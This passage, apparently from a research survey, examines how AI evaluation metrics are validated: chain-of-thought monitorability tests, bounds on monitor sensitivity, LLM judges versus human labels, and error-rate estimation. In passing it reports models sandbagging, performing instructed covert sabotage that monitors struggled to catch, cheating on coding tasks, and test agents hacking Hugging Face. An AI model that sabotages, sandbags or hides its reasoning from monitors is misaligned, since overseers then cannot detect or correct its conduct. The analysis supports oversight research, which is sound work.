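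More fundamentally, the transfer test uses the labels that constructed cases were supposed to replace. The experts could not see the model's internal process, and wrong answers may have influenced them. If a probe fails on their labels, the constructed cases may be unnatural or the labels may be wrong. Random mistakes in the labels would also pull even a perfect probe's score towards 50%. The failure of the instructed cases is therefore a good reason to be cautious about them, but it doesn't show whether they are unfaithful in a different way from natural cases or whether the experts were looking for something else.

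The successful transfer is harder to dismiss. The hint labels came from an experiment and the expert labels came from experts reading the chains, so the two methods have few errors in common. The correctness of the answers cannot explain the result, because every expert-labelled chain in that comparison had a wrong answer. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, agreement between such different methods is evidence that both partly measure the same thing. But the agreement is weak, at 62%, and Angdembay and colleagues do not know what the shared signal is.

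## The view that a metric should be judged by what it lets overseers do

An overseer worried about sabotage needs to know whether someone reading a model's chain of thought would catch the saboteur, and may not need to know whether the chain of thought is faithful. Researchers can test whether readers catch saboteurs without first deciding whose faithfulness labels to believe. On this view, the closest practical substitute for Thorndike's ultimate criterion is success at the overseer's own task, which may be predicting what a model will do, finding a fault, repairing it or catching misconduct. The US military similarly tested soldiers on hands-on tasks because it could not measure their performance in combat.

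In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this case about OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning. They imagine a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is not fully faithful because it omits a step, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. For monitoring to work, the text must contain the relevant information and the monitor must be able to understand it. They argue that complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement and is hard or impossible to measure.

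### Changing the input and asking a monitor

The same team's 2025 paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced the intervention test. A researcher runs a model many times on a question, then many times with something added, such as a note suggesting that the answer is B. If the model now chooses B more often, the note must have caused some of those choices. A monitor, usually another language model, reads each chain of thought and decides whether the note influenced the answer. Because the change in behaviour shows that the note had an effect, nobody has to label a chain as faithful.

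The difficulty is that the model would sometimes have chosen B anyway. Suppose it does so in 30% of runs without the note and 60% with it. In 100 runs with the note, it chooses B 60 times, and the note caused at least 30 of those choices, but no one can tell which 30. The test therefore calculates the smallest share of the choices that the note could have caused. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates without and with the note, that share is:

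$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.6 - 0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

Let $s$ be the share of those 60 runs that the monitor flags. The test gives the monitor the benefit of the doubt by assuming that its flags fell on runs where the note mattered:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \min\left(1, \frac{s}{R}\right)$$

A monitor that flags 24 of the 60 runs has an $s$ of 0.4 and a sensitivity of 0.8. Specificity is the share of runs that the monitor rightly leaves alone, either because there was no note or because the model did not choose B. The original score takes the geometric mean of the rates for those two situations. If that comes to 0.9, the monitorability score is:

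$$\text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity} = 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags nothing also scores 0. Balanced accuracy would give both useless monitors 0.5.

Some later work drops half of the score. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) defines its monitorability score as sensitivity alone, so a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect 1.

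### How far the benefit of the doubt goes

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out how much the sensitivity formula can flatter a monitor. What an overseer wants to know is the share of choices caused by the note that the monitor flags. Fu and colleagues prove that the usual sensitivity is only an upper bound on this share, which they call causal recall, and they derive a lower bound by assuming that as many flags as possible fell on the other runs:

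$$\max\left(0, \frac{s + R - 1}{R}\right) \;\le\; \text{causal recall} \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{s}{R}\right)$$

In the example, the monitor's 24 flags could all have fallen on the 30 runs in which the model would have chosen B anyway. The true figure could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.8. The range narrows when the model rarely chooses B without the note:

| Chooses B without the note | Chooses B with the note | $R$ | Causal recall if the monitor flags 40% |
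|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 0 to 0.80 |
| 6% | 60% | 0.9 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| 0% | 60% | 1 | 0.40 |

A worthless monitor can score highly when the intervention is weak. If a note raises the rate of B only from 57% to 60%, $R$ is 0.05. A monitor that flagged a random 5% of runs would have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.95, for a score of 0.95, even though it would catch only one in twenty of the choices the note caused. The lower bound for the same monitor is 0.

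Fu and colleagues used both bounds to check whether training could make models easier to monitor. They tried three training methods that encouraged models to describe how added information affected their answers. Both bounds on the score generally rose, but for one small model on logic questions with a suggested answer, the upper bound rose by 12.45 points while the lower bound fell by 6.22. A developer who reported only the usual score would have claimed an improvement that the data do not establish. Researchers can avoid most of this ambiguity by suggesting answers that the model would almost never give unprompted.

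### Effects that are only noise

The test makes sense only for questions where the intervention changes behaviour, and researchers have to estimate that effect from a limited number of runs. The 2025 paper kept every question with a positive measured effect. When a note has no real effect, the measured effect is still positive about half the time by chance. On those questions, a monitor loses marks for correctly reporting no influence.

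Guan and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, keeping only questions where the measured effect is large compared with its standard error, creates a new problem if the same runs are then used for the score. Questions with no real effect get through the filter only when chance has made their measured effect large, and that exaggeration carries over into $R$.

Their solution is to select and score on separate runs. With 30 runs in each condition, the procedure is as follows:

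1. Randomly choose 60% of the runs in each condition, which is 18.
2. Keep the question only if the effect in those runs is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
3. Calculate the score from the other 12 runs in each condition, provided that they also show a positive effect.

Under the usual normal approximation, about 2.5% of questions with no real effect would pass the second step, and half of those would pass the third. Out of 1,000 such questions, about 12 would remain, compared with about 500 under the old rule.

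The new filter changed the interpretation of one of OpenAI's results. During a long run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, the monitorability score for sandbagging had appeared to fall. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, so a falling score could have meant that the model was learning to hide it. Guan and colleagues found that the intervention's effect had been shrinking towards zero. The model was often giving wrong answers other than the one the prompt had suggested, which looked more like ordinary mistakes than sandbagging. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions passed the new filter, so the team would no longer report a score for that period.

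Strict filtering discards some real effects. With 18 runs in each condition, a note that actually raises the rate of B from 30% to 60% would pass the second step only about half the time. The filter will also keep different questions for different models, so two models' scores may not be based on the same set.

### Results from models in 2026

Monitorability was only weakly linked to capability in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), and the link varied between models and subjects. The study trained two small models on tasks with checkable answers and tracked their monitorability scores, mostly using hints like the note about B. The training data mattered more than capability. Adding a final stage of instruction-following training raised the peak average score from 0.542 to 0.639 for one model and from 0.420 to 0.566 for the other, although these versions also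 had more training in total.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the written reasoning. If they are right, a model can become easier to monitor without its reasoning becoming more faithful. Supporters of the task-based view can take this as a reason to measure monitorability directly, but it also means that monitorability may not be good evidence of faithfulness.

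OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a significant decline at most output lengths, even for a monitor with the full context. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage secretly, monitors that could see its actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning.

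That last comparison raises the question of how much the reasoning adds. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask developers to report "uplift", the improvement in a monitor's performance when it sees the reasoning as well as the actions, compared with the actions alone. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misconduct from the reasoning alone, 90% from the actions alone and 93% from both. The reasoning reveals most of the misconduct, but its uplift is only three percentage points. Davies and Bearman also ask for the proportion of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitoring system, along with three other indicators. When they checked disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026, no company had reported the full set, though every indicator appeared in at least one company's disclosures.

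### Explanation utility and debugging utility

The same kind of subtraction can show whether explanations of a model's internals help people. Barez and colleagues define two measures:

$$\text{explanation utility} = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{none})$$

$$\text{debugging utility} = P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{none})$$

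To measure whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behavior, a researcher shows it to them and asks them to predict what the model will do on new inputs. To measure whether it helps them repair a fault, the researcher has them try and then tests whether the repair works. If people correctly predict 70% of the model's answers with the explanation and 60% without it, the explanation utility is the difference, 0.10. People don't have to rate the explanation, so it can't score well merely by sounding convincing.

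Comparing people who receive an explanation with people who receive none may still overstate the explanation's value, because receiving one may lead people to spend longer on the task or take it more seriously. A third group could receive an explanation of a different feature, as in Chen's tests of automated interpretability scores. If this group improves as much as the group with the right explanation, the explanation's content did not cause the improvement.

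An explanation can also be useful to people without helping them debug the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, with its random highlights, would help people predict the model's mistakes but not do much to help fix them, because people couldn't learn from the highlights what caused a mistake. An overseer who only has to decide when to trust an answer could use such a system, but an engineer would need something closer to a faithful explanation.

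Barez and colleagues acknowledge that these studies are expensive. A researcher needs about 350 independent predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Predictions by the same person are not fully independent, so the researcher also needs many participants.

### Whether interpretability scores predict practical success

Because human studies are expensive, developers would like to replace them with a cheaper score. They can check whether a score is a reasonable substitute by testing whether it rises with practical success across a range of tools. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark that Barez and colleagues describe, makes part of this comparison possible for sparse autoencoders. It combines measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations with practical tasks, such as using its features to remove gender bias. Its developers,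 Karvonen and colleagues, found that gains on the usual proxy measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

The sample size in such a comparison is the number of autoencoders, regardless of how many features each one has. With ten autoencoders, the correlation between score and success must be at least about 0.63 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. A study with a few autoencoders and thousands of features can easily look more conclusive than it is.

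A high summary score for a whole model can also be weak evidence of practical success. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In an earlier round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on such tasks, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They explain that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, while real work requires a model to gather context and use tools.

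Epoch's result still depends on human judgment, because staff decided what counted as good work. But an employer is well placed to judge whether work is usable, and the grades apply to the work Epoch wants done. Another organisation with different work might find the same models good enough.

### The user, the monitor and the task

Success at a task depends on the user's skill as well as the tool under test. A skilled engineer with a poor explanation may repair a fault that a beginner with a good one cannot. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation can be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in the subject the model is working on, or the reverse. Randomly assigning people to groups prevents skill from favouring one group on average, but the measured benefit still applies only to people like the participants.

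Researchers disagree about whether monitorability depends on the monitor. Xiong and colleagues define it as an intrinsic property of the model being monitored, regardless of the monitor's capability. Fu and colleagues say it depends on both the model and the monitor's set-up. The scores support Fu and colleagues' view, since a better monitor can raise the score even when the reasoning stays the same. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is harder to monitor than the last should use the same monitor for both, but checking whether oversight will work after release requires testing the monitor that will actually be running.

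Results also vary between tasks. Xiong and colleagues found that training one model on science questions made it markedly less monitorable on code and sandbagging. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on six of the evaluations from *Monitoring Monitorability* to test whether models that can follow instructions about how to write their reasoning are harder to monitor. The answer depended on both the kind of instruction and the evaluation, so an average over all six evaluations would hide the differences between them.

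A monitor that notices when a model uses a hint may still miss misconduct, because a model that readily mentions a note about answer B may have no reason to hide it. *Monitoring Monitorability* therefore also tests for outcomes that researchers can identify from the model's actions, such as cheating on a coding task meant to be impossible. These tests are closer to what overseers worry about, but they depend on the researcher labelling the outcome correctly. If a capable model finds an honest solution to the "impossible" task, the test will count it as cheating.

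### Predictive and concurrent validation

Personnel psychologists check a test against job performance in two ways. In predictive validation, they test applicants, set the scores aside and measure performance months or years later. One example is the wartime trial that admitted men to pilot training regardless of their scores. In concurrent validation, they test people who already do the job and compare the scores with current performance. This is much quicker, but existing employees have passed earlier selection, have learned on the job and may not try as hard as applicants do.

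Most validation of AI metrics is concurrent, meaning that the metric and the standard it is checked against are measured at about the same time. A judge and a panel grade the same text, or an intervention test records a model's behaviour and the monitor's verdict in the same runs. A predictive study would record a metric's scores before a model's release and later compare them with what the model did and what its overseers caught. That would show whether the metric still worked after testing ended and users brought new tasks.

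Such a study can go wrong if the metric decides which cases people investigate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are dangerous, and a monitor flags 100 runs, including 6 of the dangerous ones. If investigators examine only the flagged runs, they will find only those six, and the monitor's sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is 60%. The supervisor who has seen an employee's test score creates a similar problem. Investigators can correct for this by also examining some unflagged runs, but a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a one in three chance of including any of the four dangerous runs the monitor missed.

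### Outcomes that are too rare to count

Waiting for the worst outcomes to occur is either impractical or unacceptable. If a kind of disaster occurs once in a million runs, a researcher would need about 20 million runs to collect 20 examples, and each example would be a disaster. A record without failures is also weak evidence of safety. After $n$ independent runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so 3,000 runs without an incident are compatible with a rate of one in 1,000.

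Overseers have to rely on what Thorndike called intermediate criteria. They can stage serious misconduct, but a monitor that catches staged cases may miss natural ones. Or they can count minor real violations, such as cheating on a coding test, which are common enough to measure but may be much less well hidden than deliberate sabotage. Either way, they still have to argue for Gottfredson's second inference, that catching these cases takes the same abilities as catching the ones that matter.

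One real incident shows how little evidence there may be. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's view that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity, but it was not running at the time. OpenAI could check this by running the monitor on the agents' recorded reasoning, but that would provide only one case, from a model that has since been replaced by one whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

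## Whether a metric can be shown to be better than its human standard

If a researcher treats a panel's labels as the standard, every disagreement counts as the metric's mistake, so the metric can match the panel but never beat it. This is reasonable for a quality such as clarity, where people's opinions determine the right answer, but on a question of fact the panel may be wrong. The five views lead to different practical advice partly because they differ on whether anyone could ever detect the panel's errors.

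### A perfect metric against imperfect labels

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts, 100 are harmful. People catch 70% of the harmful texts and wrongly flag 5% of the other 900, so they flag 70 + 45 = 115 texts. A perfect metric flags exactly the 100 harmful ones.

| | People: harmful | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect metric: harmful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Perfect metric: safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
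| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Measured against people's labels, the perfect metric has a sensitivity of 61% (70 of 115) and a specificity of 97% (855 of 885). A metric that copied every human mistake would score 100% on both, although it would miss 30 harmful texts.

The perfect metric's apparent sensitivity of 61% is the share of people's flags that are correct, so it measures the panel's performance rather than the metric's. This share falls quickly as harm becomes rarer. If only 1% of the texts were harmful and people made errors at the same rates, a perfect metric would have an apparent sensitivity of 12%.

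### Correcting the harm rate

Developers often want to know what share of a model's outputs are harmful. An imperfect metric gives a biased answer, but there is a standard correction, which Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply to AI judges. Let $\theta$ be the true harm rate, $s$ the metric's sensitivity and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of safe texts it flags. The share of all texts it flags is then:

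$$q = s\theta + f(1-\theta) \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

If a metric has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it flags 12% of texts, the implied harm rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%.

Researchers usually estimate $s$ and $f$ from a sample that people have labelled. For the perfect metric, this gives the apparent rates of 0.609 and 0.034:

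$$\frac{0.100 - 0.034}{0.609 - 0.034} = 0.115$$

The metric's flag rate of 10% was right, and the correction changed it to the human rate of 11.5%. The same would happen with any metric, because the formula recovers the rate that people would have reported if they had labelled every text. This also distorts comparisons. If a developer halved the true harm rate to 5%, people would flag 8.25% of texts, and the harm rate would appear to fall by 28% instead of 50%.

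More elaborate corrections have the same limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that is plausible given the labelled sample. This makes the estimate more precise when labels are scarce. But the paper treats labels from an expensive source, such as a human expert, as the truth, so any errors in those labels remain in the result.

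The correction can also require many human labels when the judge separates the two classes poorly, because dividing by a small $s - f$ magnifies random error. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge with another model's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Only six pairings would have required fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly, even under favourable assumptions. One judge graded 84% of answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking.

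### Using known human error rates

If a researcher knows how often people make each kind of mistake, the metric's real accuracy can sometimes be recovered. Let $s_H$ and $f_H$ be a person's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, $a$ the share of texts that both the person and the metric flag, and $b$ the share that only the metric flags. Choi and colleagues give a matrix relationship that, applied to harm labels, amounts to two equations:

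$$a = s_H \cdot s\theta + f_H \cdot f(1-\theta)$$

$$b = (1-s_H) \cdot s\theta + (1-f_H) \cdot f(1-\theta)$$

The researcher can count $a$ and $b$. The unknowns are $s\theta$ and $f(1-\theta)$, the shares of texts that the metric flags correctly and incorrectly. For the perfect metric, $a$ is 0.07 and $b$ is 0.03, and solving the equations gives:

$$s\theta = \frac{0.95 \times 0.07 - 0.05 \times 0.03}{0.70 - 0.05} = 0.10 \qquad f(1-\theta) = \frac{0.70 \times 0.03 - 0.30 \times 0.07}{0.70 - 0.05} = 0$$

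The harm rate calculated from the people's own flag rate is (0.115 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.10. This correctly gives the metric a sensitivity of 0.10 / 0.10, or 100%, and no false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the metric's errors and people's errors are independent given the truth. In other words, among harmful texts, people must be just as likely to miss the ones that the metric catches as the ones that it misses. To see what happens when this fails, consider a metric exactly as accurate as people, with half of its misses and a third of its false alarms on texts that people also get wrong:

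| Metric | Real sensitivity and false-alarm rate | Apparent sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0% | 61%, 97% | 100%, 0% |
| Copy of people's labels | 70%, 5% | 100%, 100% | 168%, −6% |
| As accurate as people, with some shared errors | 70%, 5% | 61%, 95% | 99%, 2% |

The copy produces impossible figures, which would alert the researcher. The last row is more dangerous because its corrected figures are believable. A developer could report that the metric was nearly perfect and far better than people when it was no better than they were. A metric and a panel that read the same text can easily share this many errors.

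The researcher also has to estimate the human error rates. Choi and colleagues suggest using a set of adjudicated examples, meaning ones that someone has reviewed carefully to settle the right answer. If people's reliability is unknown and each text has only one label, the data are generally compatible with many different harm rates.

### Estimating error rates without the truth

Statisticians have long tried to avoid the need for right answers by using several raters. In Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, the motivating case was patient records, where nobody has the true answer to compare a clinician's entry with. Methods of this kind are called latent-class methods, because they treat the true class of each item as an unobserved variable. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

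1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error.
3. Recalculate how likely each item is to be harmful, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Estimating error rates without known correct labels depends partly on having at least as many independent figures as unknowns. Two raters giving yes-or-no labels produce four possible patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide three independent figures. There are five unknowns: the harm rate and two error rates for each rater. Three raters provide seven figures for seven unknowns, which is just enough. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough when applied to two populations with different rates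 of disease. This gives six figures for six unknowns, provided that each test has the same error rates in both populations. An AI researcher could have a metric and a panel label the outputs of two models, one more harmful than the other. But if the more harmful model also writes more subtly, the metric and the panel would probably both miss a larger share of its harmful outputs, so their error rates would differ between the models and the method's assumption would fail.

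These basic methods also assume that raters make errors independently given the truth. If two people with independent errors and the perfect metric label the 1,000 texts, a latent-class analysis will identify the metric as perfect, apart from sampling error. But if the two people always make the same mistakes, the analysis will reproduce the apparent figures. The solution that fits the data exactly is that the people are never wrong, 11.5% of the texts are harmful, and the metric has a sensitivity of 61%.

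The error can also favour the metric. If a researcher combines one careful person with three automated judges that make the same mistake, the analysis will tend to treat that mistake as the truth and rate the person as unreliable. Such an analysis might appear to show superhuman accuracy only because it included more judges than people.

Adding raters helps researchers detect some of these problems. Four raters give 15 independent figures for nine unknowns, so a researcher can check whether the data fit the assumption that raters' errors are independent. But a mistake that every rater makes produces no disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes the same limit in its own check, which looks for contradictions between models' answers and so misses shared errors that are internally consistent.

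### How often models make the same errors

Model judges are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran five small open models as judges, each with two prompts, on 1,133 pairs of responses from a benchmark with reference labels. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

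$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

Counting every vote separately, instead of counting each pair once, can change the result of a comparison. In up to 28% of samples of 100 pairs, the difference was significant only when every vote was counted separately.

Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

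Wrong reference labels could also explain this correlation, and that possibility matters for any claim that metrics are better than people. If some labels are wrong, good judges will all disagree with them, and a researcher will count those disagreements as shared errors. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong, that every strong judge gets those items right, and that each judge independently errs on 4% of the others. The judges would then appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.49, even though they share real mistakes only by chance. Their apparent error correlation with judges as weak as the small open models would be about 0.10, close to the 0.07 that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found.

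This does not show that the labels were wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among the small judges, but those judges already made so many errors that a few more would make little difference. They do not determine the cause. When strong judges agree with one another against the label, the researcher needs to examine the items to find out whether the judges or the label are right.

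Other studies have found the same pattern with different standards. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, with each item labeled by 100 people. On one benchmark, the judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Random annotator error can explain little of the judges' failure because each item had 100 labels, though the annotators could share a mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with the fixed-choice model Jev and found that the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Its data could not distinguish between several explanations, including overly literal reading by the judges and disagreement among the raters.

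Judges may also favour text from models like themselves. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cites research showing that judges prefer their own outputs, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) cites evidence of a similar preference within model families. Ba, Mancenido and Pan developed a score that estimates how likely a panel's verdict is to be wrong without using any right answers. Among the half of verdicts that the score rated least likely to be wrong, the error rate was 6% on a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 23% overall. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, it was still about 20%. Such a score can help decide which verdicts people should review, but it cannot show whether the judges or the human preferences were right where they still disagree.

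### Comparing a judge with a person fairly

Researchers often argue that a judge is better than its human standard by showing that it agrees with people more than people agree with one another. This comparison is unfair if only the judge is scored against a pooled label, because a pooled label is less noisy than one person's label.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, used a fairer comparison. They hold out one rater at a time, compare that person with the median of the others, and combine the results. They applied this matched baseline to three benchmarks from software engineering: 1,163 summaries of code with three raters each, 400 commit messages (notes in which programmers describe a change to code) with six, and 124 pieces of code rated for readability by nine. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha:

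| Items | People with one another | Held-out person with the rest | Best original judge with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, all | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Commit messages explaining why, all | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages explaining why, contested | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Adequacy of summaries of Java code, contested | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The judge beats the first-column figure in every row. It does worse than the held-out person on both complete sets, though the difference on readability is not statistically significant. Its lead on contested commit messages shrinks to 0.06, which is also not significant.

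The last row still appears to show a large advantage for the judge, GPT-4-turbo. He and colleagues tested this by putting a person in the judge's place. They used two of the three raters to pick out the contested summaries, then scored the remaining rater against those two. That rater led the matched baseline by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. The judge's apparent advantage therefore did not require any special ability.

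An automated judge can seem to agree with human labelers more than they agree with each other because of how researchers chose the items. Suppose two equally careful people label texts as harmful or safe, and a researcher keeps only the texts on which they differ. The two labelers agree on none of those texts. A third person must agree with one of them on every text, so this person will seem closer to the pair than they are to each other. An automated judge has the same advantage if its labels weren't used to select the texts.

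He and colleagues also tried newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and found no consistent improvement over the original ones. This is good evidence against claims that these judges were closer to the panel than people were. It is weaker evidence about whether the judges or people were more accurate, because the standard is still the panel's opinion.

For the 1,000 texts, if two people make independent errors, one has an apparent sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 93% when scored against the other. The perfect metric beats that baseline, with 61% and 97%. But if the two people always make the same mistakes, one scores 100% against the other, and the perfect metric does much worse. Beating the baseline is not conclusive either, because a metric can do so by following the panel's shared mistakes with less random error than any one member. He and colleagues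 acknowledge that a metric can be closer to people's ratings than other people are without being more accurate.

### Errors in the answer key

Researchers have sometimes shown that the metric or model was right and the human standard was wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems and solutions, and a computer could check each answer, which was usually numerical. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems when it could search the web.

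At first, Astra appeared to have got several more wrong. Chandra and colleagues examined these cases and consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case. An evaluation that only compared Astra's answers with the experts' original solutions would have counted the experts' errors as Astra's.

The experts could settle the matter from the physics itself by rechecking each calculation and finding the faulty step, so nobody had to decide whose judgment to trust. They also had no obvious reason to admit a mistake they had not made. Rechecking did not always prove the models right. For example, Chandra and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 got one answer wrong because it used initial data from a published paper instead of the data in the problem.

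This kind of error seems to be common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and attributed 63% of the error cases they examined to faults in the benchmarks. Where possible, they corrected the reference solution or added an assumption to the problem so that it had a single answer.

In these audits, researchers choose which cases to review by looking for disagreement between the model and the answer key. If a model and an expert make the same mistake, the model's answer matches the key and is unlikely to be reviewed. The audits therefore find cases where the model was wrongly marked down more easily than cases where it was wrongly given credit. The 63% also applies only to the audited error cases, not to all problems.

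### When a model of a judge beats the judge

A formula can also outperform the people whose judgments it was fitted to. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. They had rated how psychotic each of 861 patients seemed, based on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to predict each psychologist's ratings from the scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

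Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas with the recorded diagnoses. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas had 0.31. In 25 of 29 cases, the formula did better than the psychologist whose ratings it was modeled on. Most formulas still did better when Goldberg built them on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest.

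The reason is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate two identical profiles differently, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. The cost is that a linear formula loses any skill the psychologist has at recognising more complicated patterns. Goldberg expresses the trade-off like this:

$$r_{\text{formula}} - r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

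$R_e$ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, $R_s$ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings, and $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. $C$ measures how much the judge's departures from a linear formula help. With the average values of 0.46, 0.77, 0.68 and 0.08, the formula fitted to the judge's ratings gains about 0.07 over the judge from consistency and loses about 0.05 from missing nonlinear patterns.

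The mean rating of all 29 psychologists did even better. Its correlation with the diagnosis was 0.35, while a formula fitted to that mean reached only 0.33. This suggests that the individual formulas helped mostly by removing noise, which averaging more raters also does. If all the psychologists had misunderstood one of the scores, their formulas would have contained the same misunderstanding. An AI metric fitted to human labels could likewise outperform individual annotators by removing noise and still reproduce every mistake they share.

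The result is less secure than it appears from the overall figures, because it depended on diagnoses as a separate standard and the diagnoses were imperfect. Goldberg marks only three of the seven groups of patients as uncontaminated, presumably because the clinicians who diagnosed the others could have seen the questionnaire scores. That would help any formula based on those scores. The formulas did better in two of the three uncontaminated groups but worse in the largest. Weighted by the number of patients, they did worse by about 0.02 across those three groups and better by about 0.04 across the other four.

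Later work added to the evidence for formulas, while casting doubt on the idea that they worked by capturing expertise. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even linear formulas with random weights did better than real judges, as long as each weight had the correct sign. In an example from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, an equally weighted sum of students' test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgment. Faculty ratings are also opinions, but they came from people who had seen the students' work.

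### What would settle a claim of superiority

The most direct test is to adjudicate the texts on which the metric and the panel disagree. Where they give the same verdict, both are right or both are wrong, so those texts cannot show that either makes fewer errors. The perfect metric disagrees with the panel on 75 texts, and an adjudicator who could find the truth would side with the metric every time. The metric that is as accurate as people and shares some of their errors disagrees with the panel on 90 texts, and the adjudicator would side with each 45 times. The correction that assumed independence had made this second metric look nearly perfect.

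If a metric is right in 70% of its disagreements with the human standard, about 50 disagreements are enough to give a researcher an 80% chance of showing that it is right more than half the time. The researcher should count missed harms and false alarms separately, because a metric could be right more often overall by raising fewer false alarms while missing more dangerous texts.

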